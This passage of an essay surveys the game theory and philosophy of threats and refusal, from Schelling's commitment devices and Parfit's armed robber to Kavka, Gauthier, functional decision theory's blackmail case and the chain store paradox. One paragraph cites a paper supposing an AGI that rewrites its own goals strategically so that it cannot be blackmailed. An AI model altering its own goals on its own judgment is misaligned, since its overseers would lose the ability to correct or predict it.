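Threateners seldom know for certain what a target will do. Let *p* be the chance that the target complies, *g* the threatener's gain if it does, and *c* the threatener's loss from doing the harm if it doesn't. A threatener that binds itself gets *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and one that stays silent gets 0. Binding is therefore worthwhile if

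*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

In the base game, *g* is 5 and *c* is 2, so a threat is worth making only if the chance of compliance is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the threatener thinks the chance of refusal is three in four, it should stay silent, so the target doesn't have to convince it that refusal is certain. The target benefits further if using the binding device lowers the threatener's payoff by *b* whether or not the threat succeeds. The threshold then rises to (*c* + *b*)/(*g* + *c*), so a *b* of 0.5 raises it from 29% to 36%.

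The table shows how the threshold moves when one feature of the base game changes.

| Change to the base game | *g* | *c* | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Doing the harm costs the threatener 20 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Doing the harm costs the threatener 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| The threatener demands only 1 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The harm follows only 26% of refusals | 5 | 0.52 | 9% |

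A smaller demand makes a responsive target more willing to comply, but it also gives the threatener less to gain, so the threatener needs to be more confident that the target is responsive at all for the threat to be worth making.

The last row is unfavorable to refusers because a 26% chance of harm is still enough to move a responsive target, and it cuts the threatener's average loss from a refusal to about a quarter. Schelling showed that, in general, the risk of harm has to be high enough to move a responsive target but low enough for the threatener to bear the refusals it expects. If no level of risk meets both conditions, no threat is worth making.

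Larger harms leave more room between the two limits. If the harm were 2,000 and carrying it out still cost the threatener only 2, a risk just above one in 400 would be enough, and the threat would be worth making if about one target in a thousand complied. So a reputation for refusing protects a target best against threateners that must do all of the harm or none of it.

### Refusers who look like payers

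If the threatener can't tell refusers from payers, it has to decide based on the share of payers among its possible targets. Suppose 60 targets in 100 would pay. A bound threat then brings the threatener 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2, or 2.2 on average, so it threatens all 100. Being firm doesn't protect the refusers or anyone else, and they lose 20 each, while the payers lose 5 each.

If 72 of the 100 were refusers, the average would be slightly below zero and the threatener would leave everyone alone. The 28 payers would then be just as safe as the refusers. Hidden refusers therefore do either worse than payers or the same. A target whose disposition nobody can see has no selfish reason to be a refuser, unless its own refusal is what makes threats unprofitable.

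A target that refuses does better than one that pays only if the threatener is good enough at recognising refusers. Suppose the threatener always threatens targets that would pay, and mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A payer loses 5 and a refuser loses 20*e* on average, so the refuser does better if *e* is below 1/4, the same fraction as the critical risk.

The threatener's judgment has to be much better when the harm is large compared with the demand. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on how to choose when others can predict one's choices, has an example in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 and the threatened harm is worth $1,000,000. The blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay with probability 0.0009. Someone who always refuses therefore loses $900 on average, against $1,000 for someone who always pays. If the error rate were slightly above one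 in a thousand, refusing would be the more expensive policy. (These are averages over the whole policy. Whether a refuser should still refuse with the blackmail letter in hand is a separate dispute.)

A target that would refuse can't prove it just by saying so, because a target that would give in has reason to say the same thing. Past refusals can also be weak evidence. Parfit noted that people who would give in to a serious threat might still ignore a trivial one, because looking like a threat-ignorer would be worth the small loss. Onlookers know this, so they can infer little about how someone would respond to a serious threat from seeing them ignore a trivial one. Parfit thought this would make it hard for real people, who are neither transparent nor wholly opaque, to convince others that they ignore threats.

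### How a target becomes unresponsive

A target can get round the problem by changing its circumstances, which are often easier to inspect than its character. Perhaps the simplest method is to make compliance impossible. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff as well as the money, because no threat can make them open it early. Schelling mentioned trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. He also described police officers carrying numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase. Once an officer had written down the car's licence number, before speaking to the driver, he could no longer let the driver off. Similarly, a person who feared extortion could have a court impound his assets, or break the hand he used to sign cheques.

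If the threatener wants to stop the target from doing something, the target can do it first, which leaves nothing to deter. A target that can't finish in time can begin in a way that commits it to finishing. Schelling's example is an invasion that opens with a small advance force. The force is too weak to win the objective, but withdrawing it would be so humiliating that nobody expects the government to do so. The government can then prepare its main army without inviting a deterrent threat. Acting first helps less against a demand for money, because the target would have to get rid of the money to be safe.

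Targets can also make themselves hard to reach. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Schelling suggested that a law requiring a kidnap victim's friends and relatives to be confined immediately might ruin the kidnapper's hope of a ransom, though he wasn't confident it was practical. A witness in custody may guess that somebody wants him to lie, but nobody can tell him what to say.

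A limited agenda has a similar effect in negotiations. A country bargaining with another over tariffs on cheese and cars might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff purely as punishment. If the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss other goods, the first country has to save that threat for another occasion.

Schelling applied the same idea to soldiers facing a riot. Local police have to go on living among the rioters, who can threaten them with later revenge without saying a word. Outsiders are harder to threaten. He thought soldiers should also keep moving, avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd could see that no message was getting through. His example was the Detroit race riot of 1943, in which, by his account, outside troops succeeded where the local police had failed. The example is only suggestive, since soldiers may differ from local police in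 other ways.

Failing to understand a threat protects a target even when there is no barrier between the parties. Schelling had heard secondhand that patients in mental hospitals often seemed to cultivate attitudes that made them hard to discipline with threats. He mentioned his own small children in the same context.

Other devices leave the target able to hear and obey, but change what it stands to lose. In the base game, insurance that pays the target more than 15 if the harm occurs brings its loss from refusing below 5, so it will refuse out of self-interest. (Insurance that refunds the payment would have the opposite effect.) Schelling gives the half-serious example of two drivers contesting the right of way. The first to insure himself fully and visibly against every consequence of a crash no longer has a reason to avoid one, so the other has to yield. The second driver can't buy the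 same cover, because no company would now sell it to him.

A penalty for complying can also deter a threat, by making compliance worse than the threatened harm. In the base game, any penalty above 15 does this. Schelling recalled that English law once made it a grave offence to buy off the pirates who raided the coast. Such a law may protect people from extortion, though it looks cruel to punish the victims. It requires that the authorities be able to discover payments and that the pirates know this. Otherwise the victims may pay in secret, or obey the law and still be raided. Schelling used the law to illustrate the logic and gave no evidence of how well it had worked. Modern bans on paying ransoms raise the same question.

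The secret ballot prevents threats in another way, by keeping the threatener from checking whether the target complied. Schelling stressed that the secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters were free to show their ballots, a threatener could order them to do it. A threat works only if refusing makes harm more likely than complying does. When voters can't prove how they voted, any punishment is unrelated to their votes, so even a threat of death gives them no reason to vote differently. The protection is weaker for groups, since a threatener who can see the totals for a village can still punish the whole village.

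Electronic voting may give a threatener more chances to interfere. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* calls a voting system coercion-resistant if voters can always vote as they intend while appearing to meet all the threatener's demands. The definition assumes that the threatener can interact with the voter before, during and after the vote.

Most of these devices block welcome offers along with threats. A bank can't open a time lock early for an honest customer, and if extortionists can't reach someone, friends can't either. A target would rather be unresponsive only to threats, but that is harder to arrange. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-like abilities, that might rewrite its own goals for strategic reasons. Blackmailers would probably leave it alone if they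 believed it would never give in. But the change would not be straightforward, because the machine should still be willing, for example, to bribe some of its enemies to become allies.

### The armed robber

Schelling remarked in passing that a person might evade extortion by drugging his own brain. Parfit turned the remark into a story called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who can't arrive for fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold. He says he will start shooting the owner's children one by one if he doesn't have the gold in five minutes.

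Handing over the gold would be unwise because the family could tell the police the make and number of the robber's car, so he may well kill them all once he has it. But if the owner ignores him, the robber may well kill one child to show that he is serious about the others. The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows some before the robber can stop him. He is soon reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them. When the robber tries torture, the owner cries out in agony and asks him to continue. The robber now has no way to make the owner open the safe, so he can only run.

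The drug makes the threat useless because the owner no longer tries to avoid what the robber threatens. Handing over the gold would have been unwise because the robber could not credibly promise to spare the witnesses afterwards. The drug also reduces this danger, since the robber has less reason to kill a man who seems incapable of noting down a car's number. The owner might hurt himself or the children while the drug lasts, but Parfit thought this risk small because the owner has no gun. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational for a while.

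All four premises hold here. The robber wants only the gold, and he has no later victims to impress. He can see that the owner has stopped responding, and shooting the children would use up time he needs to escape. The torture matters because without it the robber might suspect that the owner was acting. A sane man could easily babble, but he would find it much harder to ask for more pain and mean it.

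### Obstinacy has to come first

The robber had made his threat before the owner took the drug, but he had not bound himself to carry it out, so he could still leave. Suppose he had posted an accomplice outside with orders to shoot the children unless the safe opened within five minutes, and had no way to call him off. The drug would then have kept the safe shut and guaranteed that the children died.

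Schelling insisted that the target has to show its disbelief or obstinacy before the threatener commits itself. Showing it after the commitment but before the harm is due doesn't help. A target that leaves town the day before the threatener decides whether to bind itself may get 0. If it leaves the day after the threatener has bound itself, it loses 20, because the threatener's messenger finds nobody at home and the harm follows automatically.

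The threatener also has to believe that the target will ignore the threat. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance or obstinacy might be the best protection, because it is likely to be more convincing than pretence. But an oblivious target won't think to tell the threatener that it is oblivious. If the threatener doesn't notice and binds itself, both sides lose, just as they would if a responsive target had decided at the last moment not to respond.

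A target may not know whether the threatener has already bound itself. Schelling noted that commitments often become firm gradually, through a series of actions, and that news of them may arrive through newspapers or hearsay. Suppose the target in the base game can visibly and permanently give up its ability to pay, and expects to face a bound threat if it does nothing. If the threatener has not yet bound itself, giving up the ability to pay saves the target 5. If the threatener is already bound, the target loses 20 when it could have paid 5. The step is therefore worth taking only if the target puts the chance that the threatener is already bound below 25%. Above that, the target does better to keep its ability to pay, so that it can still choose to lose 5 rather than 20 if the bound threat arrives.

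## Whether standing firm is rational when the moment comes

Suppose a bound threat reaches a target that has decided to refuse. In the base game, the target loses 20 by standing firm and 5 by paying. A threatener whose threat has failed faces the same kind of choice with less at stake. Each would have gained if the other side had known beforehand that it would stand firm, but it is too late for that.

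| | Threatener, after a refusal | Target, facing a bound threat |
|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | −2 | −20 |
| Gives way | 0 | −5 |
| If the other side had foreseen firmness and given way | 5 | 0 |

Whether standing firm is rational when the moment comes is a question about agents who are held only by their own resolve and could still back down. A threatener that has left a machine to carry out the harm has nothing more to decide. Philosophers mostly approached the question from the threatener's side, because of nuclear weapons.

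### Intending what one would not want to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation is confident that a sincere threat will work, and it expects leaks or spies to expose a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

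Kavka thought it would be right for the nation to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out. This conflicts with most people's assumption that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. For example, a man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. But an intention like his normally matters only because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects the other side, and if it deters them, the act never takes place, so someone can want to have the intention without any wish to do the harm.

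But wanting the intention isn't enough to produce it. Kavka argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form it, even by gritting his teeth and pledging to retaliate. A rational intention is a disposition to act because of the reasons one sees for the act, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. A vengeful agent could form the intention, so the good agent may have to make himself worse, perhaps through a programme of re-education that leaves him willing to retaliate. Kavka compared this altered future self to the vengeful deputies and automatic machines to which a threatener can delegate retaliation. He added that an agent who is already vengeful may be obliged not to reform.

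Kavka admitted that these conclusions were hard to accept. Of three people who face such a situation, one refuses to corrupt himself, one succeeds in corrupting himself, and one sincerely tries but fails. Kavka suspected that we would admire the third person most.

War and mass killing make it difficult to tell how much of this puzzle is moral. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) uses a case that involves neither. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A brain scanner will check her intention at midnight. If she passes, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning, and she need not drink the toxin to keep it.

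She would happily be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so she expects not to drink it, which means she doesn't intend to. Planning to form the intention and then drop it won't help, because that is already a plan not to drink. The contract also excludes the usual ways of binding herself, such as signing away her fortune if she doesn't drink, hiring a hitman to enforce the plan, or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

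Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under our control. A person can't believe whatever she is paid to believe, because evidence constrains belief, and reasons for acting constrain intention in the same way. The threatener in the base game has a similar problem, since it has a good reason to intend the harm and no reason to carry it out. But the woman drinks the toxin after her plan has worked, while a threatener has to carry out the harm only if its plan has failed.

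### Gauthier's first answer

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs several arguments for this. In the most direct one, a rational agent can't intend to do something irrational, and intending to retaliate is rational because it prevents the attack, so retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh's first reaction was that this is a bad argument. It would be useful to the agent if retaliation were rational, but that doesn't make it rational.

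Gauthier had a better argument, that a rational agent should choose between dispositions rather than between individual acts. A threatener who picks the best act at each moment gets 0 in the base game, because the target can see that it would back down. A threatener who picks the most profitable disposition and then acts on it gets 5 if the target can recognise the disposition. Gauthier thought that if it was rational to acquire the disposition, it was also rational to act on it, even after the target had refused.

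The philosopher Mark Vorobej replied that retaliation would be irrational even if Gauthier were right about dispositions. Before an attack, it is best to have a disposition to retaliate, but once the attack has come, it is best to have a disposition not to. An agent that always has the most profitable disposition would therefore drop its disposition to retaliate when attacked, and an enemy could predict this.

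Gauthier answered that the agent had already allowed for the chance that the threat would fail when it chose its disposition, so it shouldn't recalculate. MacIntosh thought this did not help, because the original calculation included the chance of deterring the attack. That chance is now gone, so the retaliatory disposition can produce only the harm. At that point, it would also be better to be the kind of agent that reconsiders.

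MacIntosh nevertheless believed that retaliation could be rational. He thought everyone had wrongly treated the agent's preferences as fixed. An agent that wants to minimize harm may have good reason to acquire a preference for retaliating, and if it then retaliated, it would be doing what it most wanted. This preference is much like the indignation that protects Frank's briefcase owner, except that the agent acquires it for a reason.

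### Separate verdicts

The American philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he pointed out that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and he held that an agent should do only the first. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it required, and Lewis asked why not. Both used "irrational act" to mean one that should not be performed, so they weren't disagreeing about words. Lewis did regret that doing the right thing today might cause the wrong thing tomorrow.

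He excluded two kinds of case from the problem. The threatener does not need to form the intention if a bluff, a machine or a fear of uncontrolled rage would deter just as well. If it has staked its reputation, so that doing the harm would serve a real purpose, it should carry out the threat.

Lewis also considered an objection close to MacIntosh's later view. It holds that giving oneself an intention requires giving oneself a desire that will lead to the act, and that acting on a desire one has is rational. He replied that acting on the new desire is rational only in a minimal sense if that desire doesn't fit with the rest of what the agent wants. That seems right for a desire implanted by hypnosis, but it is less clear for the kind of vengefulness Lewis described a few pages later, which he thought was inseparable from loving one's country.

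Lewis was willing to call the officers who stand ready to launch the missiles both benefactors, for protecting their country, and fiends, for what they were prepared to do. He didn't see why anyone except God would need a single verdict on them. He also thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual American nuclear policy.

Parfit took a similar view, which he called "rational irrationality". His armed robbery story is one example, but his island story is a harder test because the former slave's disposition to ignore threats leads to both men's deaths. Parfit thought the former slave's last refusal was irrational, even though he had been right to acquire the disposition. If Parfit was right, the same verdict applies to both targets and threateners that stand firm.

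### Gauthier changes his mind

Gauthier returned to the subject ten years later in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he argues at length with an objector who, he says, might be Parfit. He grants that the objector's position is consistent, but complains that it makes rationality self-defeating, since a person who reasons correctly will sometimes do worse than she could have, and her best remedy is to find a way around her own reasoning. If another account of rationality avoids this, he thinks we should prefer it.

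His main example is a pair of farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The one with the earlier crop would gladly help his neighbour later in return for help now. But once his harvest is in, helping would bring him nothing. He is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation. The neighbour knows all this and is a good judge of sincerity, so neither helps the other.

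Gauthier proposed that an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves him at least as well off as if he had made none, even if breaking it would now be better for him. Otherwise he should do whatever is best from here on. By this test, the farmer should return the help, because harvesting together is better for him than harvesting alone. The woman in the toxin puzzle should drink, and Gauthier thought it mad not to be someone who would, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

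A failed threat does not pass this test, because carrying it out in the base game gives the threatener −2, while never making the threat would have given it 0. So the threatener should back down, and since it can foresee this, it can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier found this somewhat embarrassing, since he had defended nuclear deterrence more than once.

Gauthier considered keeping his old view in a different form. He wondered whether an agent should carry out any threat that was a good bet when it made it. With a 90% chance of compliance, a threat in the base game is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2, or 4.3, and the threatener knew that it might be unlucky. He rejected this version because, when the target refuses, the threatener learns that it was mistaken to believe threatening was its best option. Someone who carries out an assurance after the other side has helped learns of no such mistake.

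But his new test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose that helping each other has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Giving an assurance is worth 6.4 to him on average, so it beats harvesting alone. But if helping each other turns out to be worth nothing, honouring the assurance leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so he won't honour it. His neighbour would get 10 from an exchange of help, 9 by refusing to help, and nothing by helping without return. With an 80% chance of getting help back, helping is worth only 8 on average to the neighbour, who therefore refuses.

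To recover such bargains, Gauthier allowed agents to adopt policies and judge each act by comparing life under the policy with life without it. By this test, it is again rational to carry out some threats. Suppose a threatener makes the base game's demand to ten targets and eight of them pay. It gains 40 from those eight and loses 4 by punishing the two that refuse. It is still 36 better off than it would be without the policy, so by Gauthier's test it should carry out both threats.

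The threats he called apocalyptic remain irrational. If doing the harm would leave the threatener 200 worse off, a single failure would cancel the gains from forty successes, and a threatener with fewer successes than that would do better to back down. It can't sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely failure is.

Appealing to a policy may not answer Lewis. After the tenth target has refused, the threatener already has its 40, and doing the harm only takes 2 away. Gauthier can say that only an agent willing to do the harm could have earned the 40. Lewis could agree, and say that the threatener was right to adopt the policy but should now stop following it.

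Gauthier said little about the target's side, though he remarked that fully rational people might adopt a policy of resisting threats, which would make it irrational to threaten them. His test can also be applied to targets. A target with a refusal policy loses 20 when a bound threat arrives. Without the policy, it would have paid 5 this time and 5 for each of the other threats that the policy has prevented or will prevent. Refusing therefore passes the test if there are at least three of those other threats, and a target whose policy prevents none should pay.

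### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen, another American philosopher, studied the problem using plans with several steps. His *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes three kinds of chooser. Myopic choosers adopt whatever plan looks best and abandon it as soon as something else looks better. Sophisticated choosers foresee that they would do this, so they consider only plans they expect to carry out, and they may pay for a device that removes their later options. Resolute choosers adopt the best plan and follow it through, even when they would not take the next step if they had not already adopted the plan.

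In the toxin puzzle, a myopic chooser plans to drink the toxin and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. She would pass the scanner only if a plan she is sure to abandon counts as an intention. A sophisticated chooser can't use any of her self-binding devices, so she doesn't win the million and doesn't get ill. A resolute chooser wins the million and is ill for a day.

Resolute choice means giving up what decision theorists call separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what still lies ahead. Working backward from the last move relies on this principle. McClennen argued for giving it up on the practical grounds that resolute people can carry out plans that others can't, and don't have to spend anything on binding themselves. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* similarly suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying to penalise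 their own later options may be needlessly roundabout.

This is a better argument for drinking the toxin than for carrying out a failed threat. The woman who drinks ends up richer than the sophisticated chooser who went home. The resolute threatener ends up with −2 after a refusal, whereas a sophisticated one that stayed silent has 0. Resolute threateners do better on average if enough targets comply, but one whose target has just refused can no longer expect to benefit from its resolve.

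The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a test that separates ordinary willpower from these cases. Roughly, a person should stick to a plan if she would later be glad she had and would regret giving it up. Someone who resolved to stop after one glass of wine and now wants a second should therefore stick to the plan. The test does not support drinking the toxin, because the woman would not regret keeping the money and pouring the toxin away. A threatener would also not regret sparing a target after a refusal, unless others were watching.

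Some defenders of resoluteness say instead that a rational person need not reopen a question she has settled. But MacIntosh objected that an agent who retaliates without reflecting has strong reason to reflect after an attack, since reflecting might prevent pointless harm. If the agent has made itself unresponsive to such reasons, it is no longer making a rational choice.

Andreou thinks that part of the conflict comes from judging acts and ways of deliberating by different standards. People usually judge the threatener's disposition as a whole, including all the cases in which it works, but judge the act of carrying out the threat at the moment it is done. If they judged both at that moment, the disposition would look as bad as the act, which was Vorobej's point. If they judged both as wholes, they would compare entire courses of action, and threatening with the resolve to follow through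 might be the best one. The verdicts agree either way, but it is still unclear which standard should guide a threatener whose target has just refused.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

The same question also arises in a dispute between two theories of choice. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it expects to have the best effects, and should treat anything the act can't affect as fixed. Lewis and other philosophers developed the theory around 1980, partly in response to puzzles in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction. A target that follows the theory pays a threatener that has bound itself, because nothing the target does now can undo the binding. A threatener that follows the theory backs down after a refusal.

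Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an alternative in *Functional Decision Theory*, suggesting that an agent should think of its choice as the output of a procedure. Two calculators working out the same sum must show the same answer, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if a predictor has worked out what the agent's procedure would do, the prediction depends on the procedure's output, even though the prediction was made earlier. According to functional decision theory, the agent should choose the output that gives the best results, counting everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

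Their "mechanical blackmail" case brings the theories into conflict. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. Publication would do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always correct. The victim learns all this from a letter that goes out when the program starts.

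A victim who follows causal decision theory reasons that the program is already running, so he must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and he pays the $1,000. The blackmailer predicted this, which is why the victim received the letter. A victim who follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if his decision procedure led him to pay or to refuse. If it led him to pay, he would lose $1,000. If it led him to refuse, the blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and never started the program, so the victim would lose nothing. He would therefore refuse, and so he never receives a letter.

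Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, published his objections on his blog in 2018. He thought it was beside the point that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because someone holding the letter is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. The only choice left is between a small loss and a large one, and under functional decision theory the victim should choose the larger.

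If the predictor is perfect, no refuser ever gets the letter, so none has to decide whether to stand firm. But real blackmailers make mistakes. In the paper's imperfect version, nine refusers in ten thousand get the letter anyway. Refusing still costs slightly less on average, but each of those nine could have saved $999,000 by paying.

A defender of refusal will say that the nine could not have paid and still had the benefits of being refusers. A rule of refusing unless a letter arrives is a rule of paying, and the blackmailer would have predicted it. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that a victim who follows causal decision theory would spend money beforehand to bind himself to refuse. They took this as a sign that the theory is flawed, much as Gauthier objected to an account of rationality that makes people outwit themselves. Someone who agrees with Lewis will see nothing wrong, because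 a disposition to refuse can be worth paying for in advance even if acting on it later is foolish.

Yudkowsky and Soares often defended functional decision theory by saying that agents who follow it do better. Schwarz replied that this depends on how one measures performance. Among agents who all have the letter, those who follow causal decision theory do far better, but if the comparison starts before the blackmailer makes her prediction, those who follow functional decision theory do better. Neither comparison is neutral, because choosing one already means deciding whether someone who refuses after getting the letter should take into account the letters he didn't get.

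Judging by policy looks less attractive in another of Schwarz's examples. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following that theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So under the theory he ought to have children and be miserable. A defender could accept this, arguing that most men who reason otherwise are never born. But the man already exists, and it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable to secure his existence.

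Gauthier's later test is stricter about refusing blackmail than functional decision theory is. Refusing costs the victim $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, so a policy of refusing would have to spare him 999 other demands for $1,000 before he was no worse off for having it. A follower of functional decision theory would refuse even the first letter he received, because he judges the policy by its average result before anyone knows whom the blackmailer will misjudge. Agents who go further and ignore everything they have learned since adopting a policy are called updateless, and other problems arise when both sides of a threat reason that way.

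A target can also be a refuser without adopting a new theory of choice. If it hates giving in to blackmail enough, refusing is rational under causal decision theory. The hatred works like a penalty for complying, and in the base game that penalty has to be more than 15.

### Twenty towns

Most people who stand firm expect to face similar situations again, which seems to give them an ordinary reason to do so. Selten tested the idea in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town one local business is considering opening a rival shop. The businesses decide in turn, from town 1 to town 20, and everyone sees what happened in earlier towns. When a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that ruins the profits of both.

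| What happens in a town | Chain store | Local business |
|---|---|---|
| Local business stays out | 5 | 1 |
| It enters; chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| It enters; chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain would like to fight the first few rivals and frighten off the rest. If it keeps out the first seventeen and shares the market with the last three, it makes 17 × 5 + 3 × 2, or 91. If it shares with all twenty, it makes 40. If ten of the first seventeen enter and it fights them all, it still makes 41.

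But in town 20, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share, and the rival will enter. Everyone knows this in town 19, so a price war there can't change what happens in town 20, and the chain will share again. The same reasoning applies to town 18 and so on back to town 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all twenty rivals enter and the chain never fights.

Selten accepted the logic but said that he would follow the deterrence strategy if he had to play as the chain, and that he had met nobody who said they would do otherwise. He attributed this to people making decisions at several levels, with formal reasoning being only one of them.

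The argument is also odd on its own terms. A business owner in town 5 who has watched four price wars has seen four events that the argument rules out. To keep believing it, he has to treat all four as mistakes and expect the chain not to make a fifth.

The argument also assumes that everyone can foresee which town is last. Suppose instead that after each town there is some chance of another, and that rivals stay out as long as the chain has fought every entrant so far but all enter once it has shared. A price war then costs the chain 2 today and protects an extra 3 in each later town, so it is worth fighting if the chance of another town is at least 40%. Without a known last town, deterrence is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because always sharing is still an equilibrium too.

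### A small doubt about the chain

Two articles published in 1982 showed that deterrence can still work with a fixed last town. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson wrote *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts wrote *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. In both, the rivals believe that the chain is probably an ordinary one with the payoffs above, but that there is a small chance it prefers to fight.

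An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early, because sharing even once would prove that it was ordinary. Kreps and Wilson's method gives exact results for Selten's numbers. A rival that enters gains 1 if the chain shares and loses 1 if the chain fights, so the rival stays out if the chance of a fight is more than one half.

In the last town, an ordinary chain always shares, so the rival stays out only if it thinks the probability that the chain prefers fighting is above 1/2. With two towns left, a probability above 1/4 is enough, because an ordinary chain would sometimes fight there to protect its reputation, which raises the total chance of a fight above 1/2. The required probability halves with each additional town. With ten towns left it is 1/1,024, so a suspicion of one in a thousand keeps rivals out of the first eleven towns.

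| Suspicion that the chain prefers fighting | Towns with no entry, out of 20 | Towns with no entry, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 81 |

When the rivals' suspicion is 1 in 1,000, the rival in town 12 enters, and an ordinary chain fights it about a quarter of the time. If the chain shares, every later rival enters. If it fights, suspicion rises to 1 in 256 and the next rival may stay out. Over twenty towns, an ordinary chain makes 73 on average, against 40 if nobody had any doubts. The number of towns at the end where rivals may enter depends only on the size of the doubt, so those towns matter less in a longer series.

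In the early towns, then, a chain that fights is acting in its own interest. Lewis had already set such cases aside, since the harm serves a purpose and he and Gauthier would both approve of it. Their dispute applies again in town 20, where an ordinary chain that had promised to fight would have to choose between getting 0 by fighting and 2 by accepting the competitor, with no later competitors to deter.

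Targets can build reputations too, but they lose more by doing so. Refusing a bound threat in the base game leaves the target 15 worse off than paying, and each later threatener it deters saves it 5, so it needs to deter more than three to come out ahead. A threatener that carries out the harm needs to convince only one onlooker. If the target expects no later threats, refusing can't improve its own position, even if it helps the next person the threatener approaches.

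## Telling a threat from a fair demand

A refusal policy needs a rule for deciding which demands to refuse, because a borrower who ignored every demand that came with a penalty would soon lose his house. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the line should be drawn carefully because giving in to extortion encourages other people to try it, whereas a successful bargain gives nobody a new reason to do harm.

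### The counterfactual test

One rule is to ask whether the party making the demand would still do the harm if it knew the target would ignore the demand. If not, the demand is a threat, and a target known to refuse can expect not to receive it. If so, the demand is a warning, and refusing won't prevent the harm.

By this test, the demand in the base game is a threat. Now change the threatener's payoff for doing the harm from −2 to +1 and leave the other payoffs alone. The threatener will do the harm whether or not the target listens, and a target that refuses loses 20. But the threatener would accept anything above 1 to hold off, and the target would pay anything below 20. Any payment between 1 and 20 therefore suits both sides, including the original demand for 5. (The threatener must also bind itself to spare a target that has paid.)

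*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) defends a refusal policy that relies on the distinction between threats and fair demands. When a reader pointed out that people who ignore their mortgage lose their homes, Samin agreed that demands like the lender's aren't threats. Similarly, a landlord has a reason to evict a tenant who doesn't pay, because the landlord can then let the flat to someone who will.

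The test has to be applied to the situation before the threatener bound itself. Otherwise, anyone who had built a machine to do the harm would pass. It also has to be applied to whoever is behind an intermediary. One of Samin's readers mentioned customer service staff who keep their jobs by sending customers away with nothing. The employee really will refuse a refund whatever the customer does, but the firm may have chosen that arrangement because it expected customers to give up. Samin would swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled downhill by itself, but not one that somebody had pushed because he expected drivers to swerve. The same applies to a threatener that made itself enjoy the harm in order to pass the test.

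The answer can also depend on how many people would ignore the demand. A state might punish a thief it knew it couldn't deter, because the punishment deters others. If it couldn't deter anyone, its only reason to punish thieves would be to keep them from stealing again. Similarly, an extortionist who harms a refuser so that onlookers will pay would do so even if he knew this target would refuse, but not if he knew the onlookers would refuse too. A target that considers only its own refusal will therefore pay any extortionist with a large enough audience. If it instead considers what would happen if everyone refused, it will reject the demand, but it will lose 20 if the others go on paying.

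Samin thought it made sense to jail people to stop them committing more crimes, but that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A reader replied that a smart person today should still heed the threat, because the state gains by making an example of people. The reader is right about someone acting alone, but Samin's claim is more plausible for a whole population that would refuse together to be deterred.

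### Worse than what?

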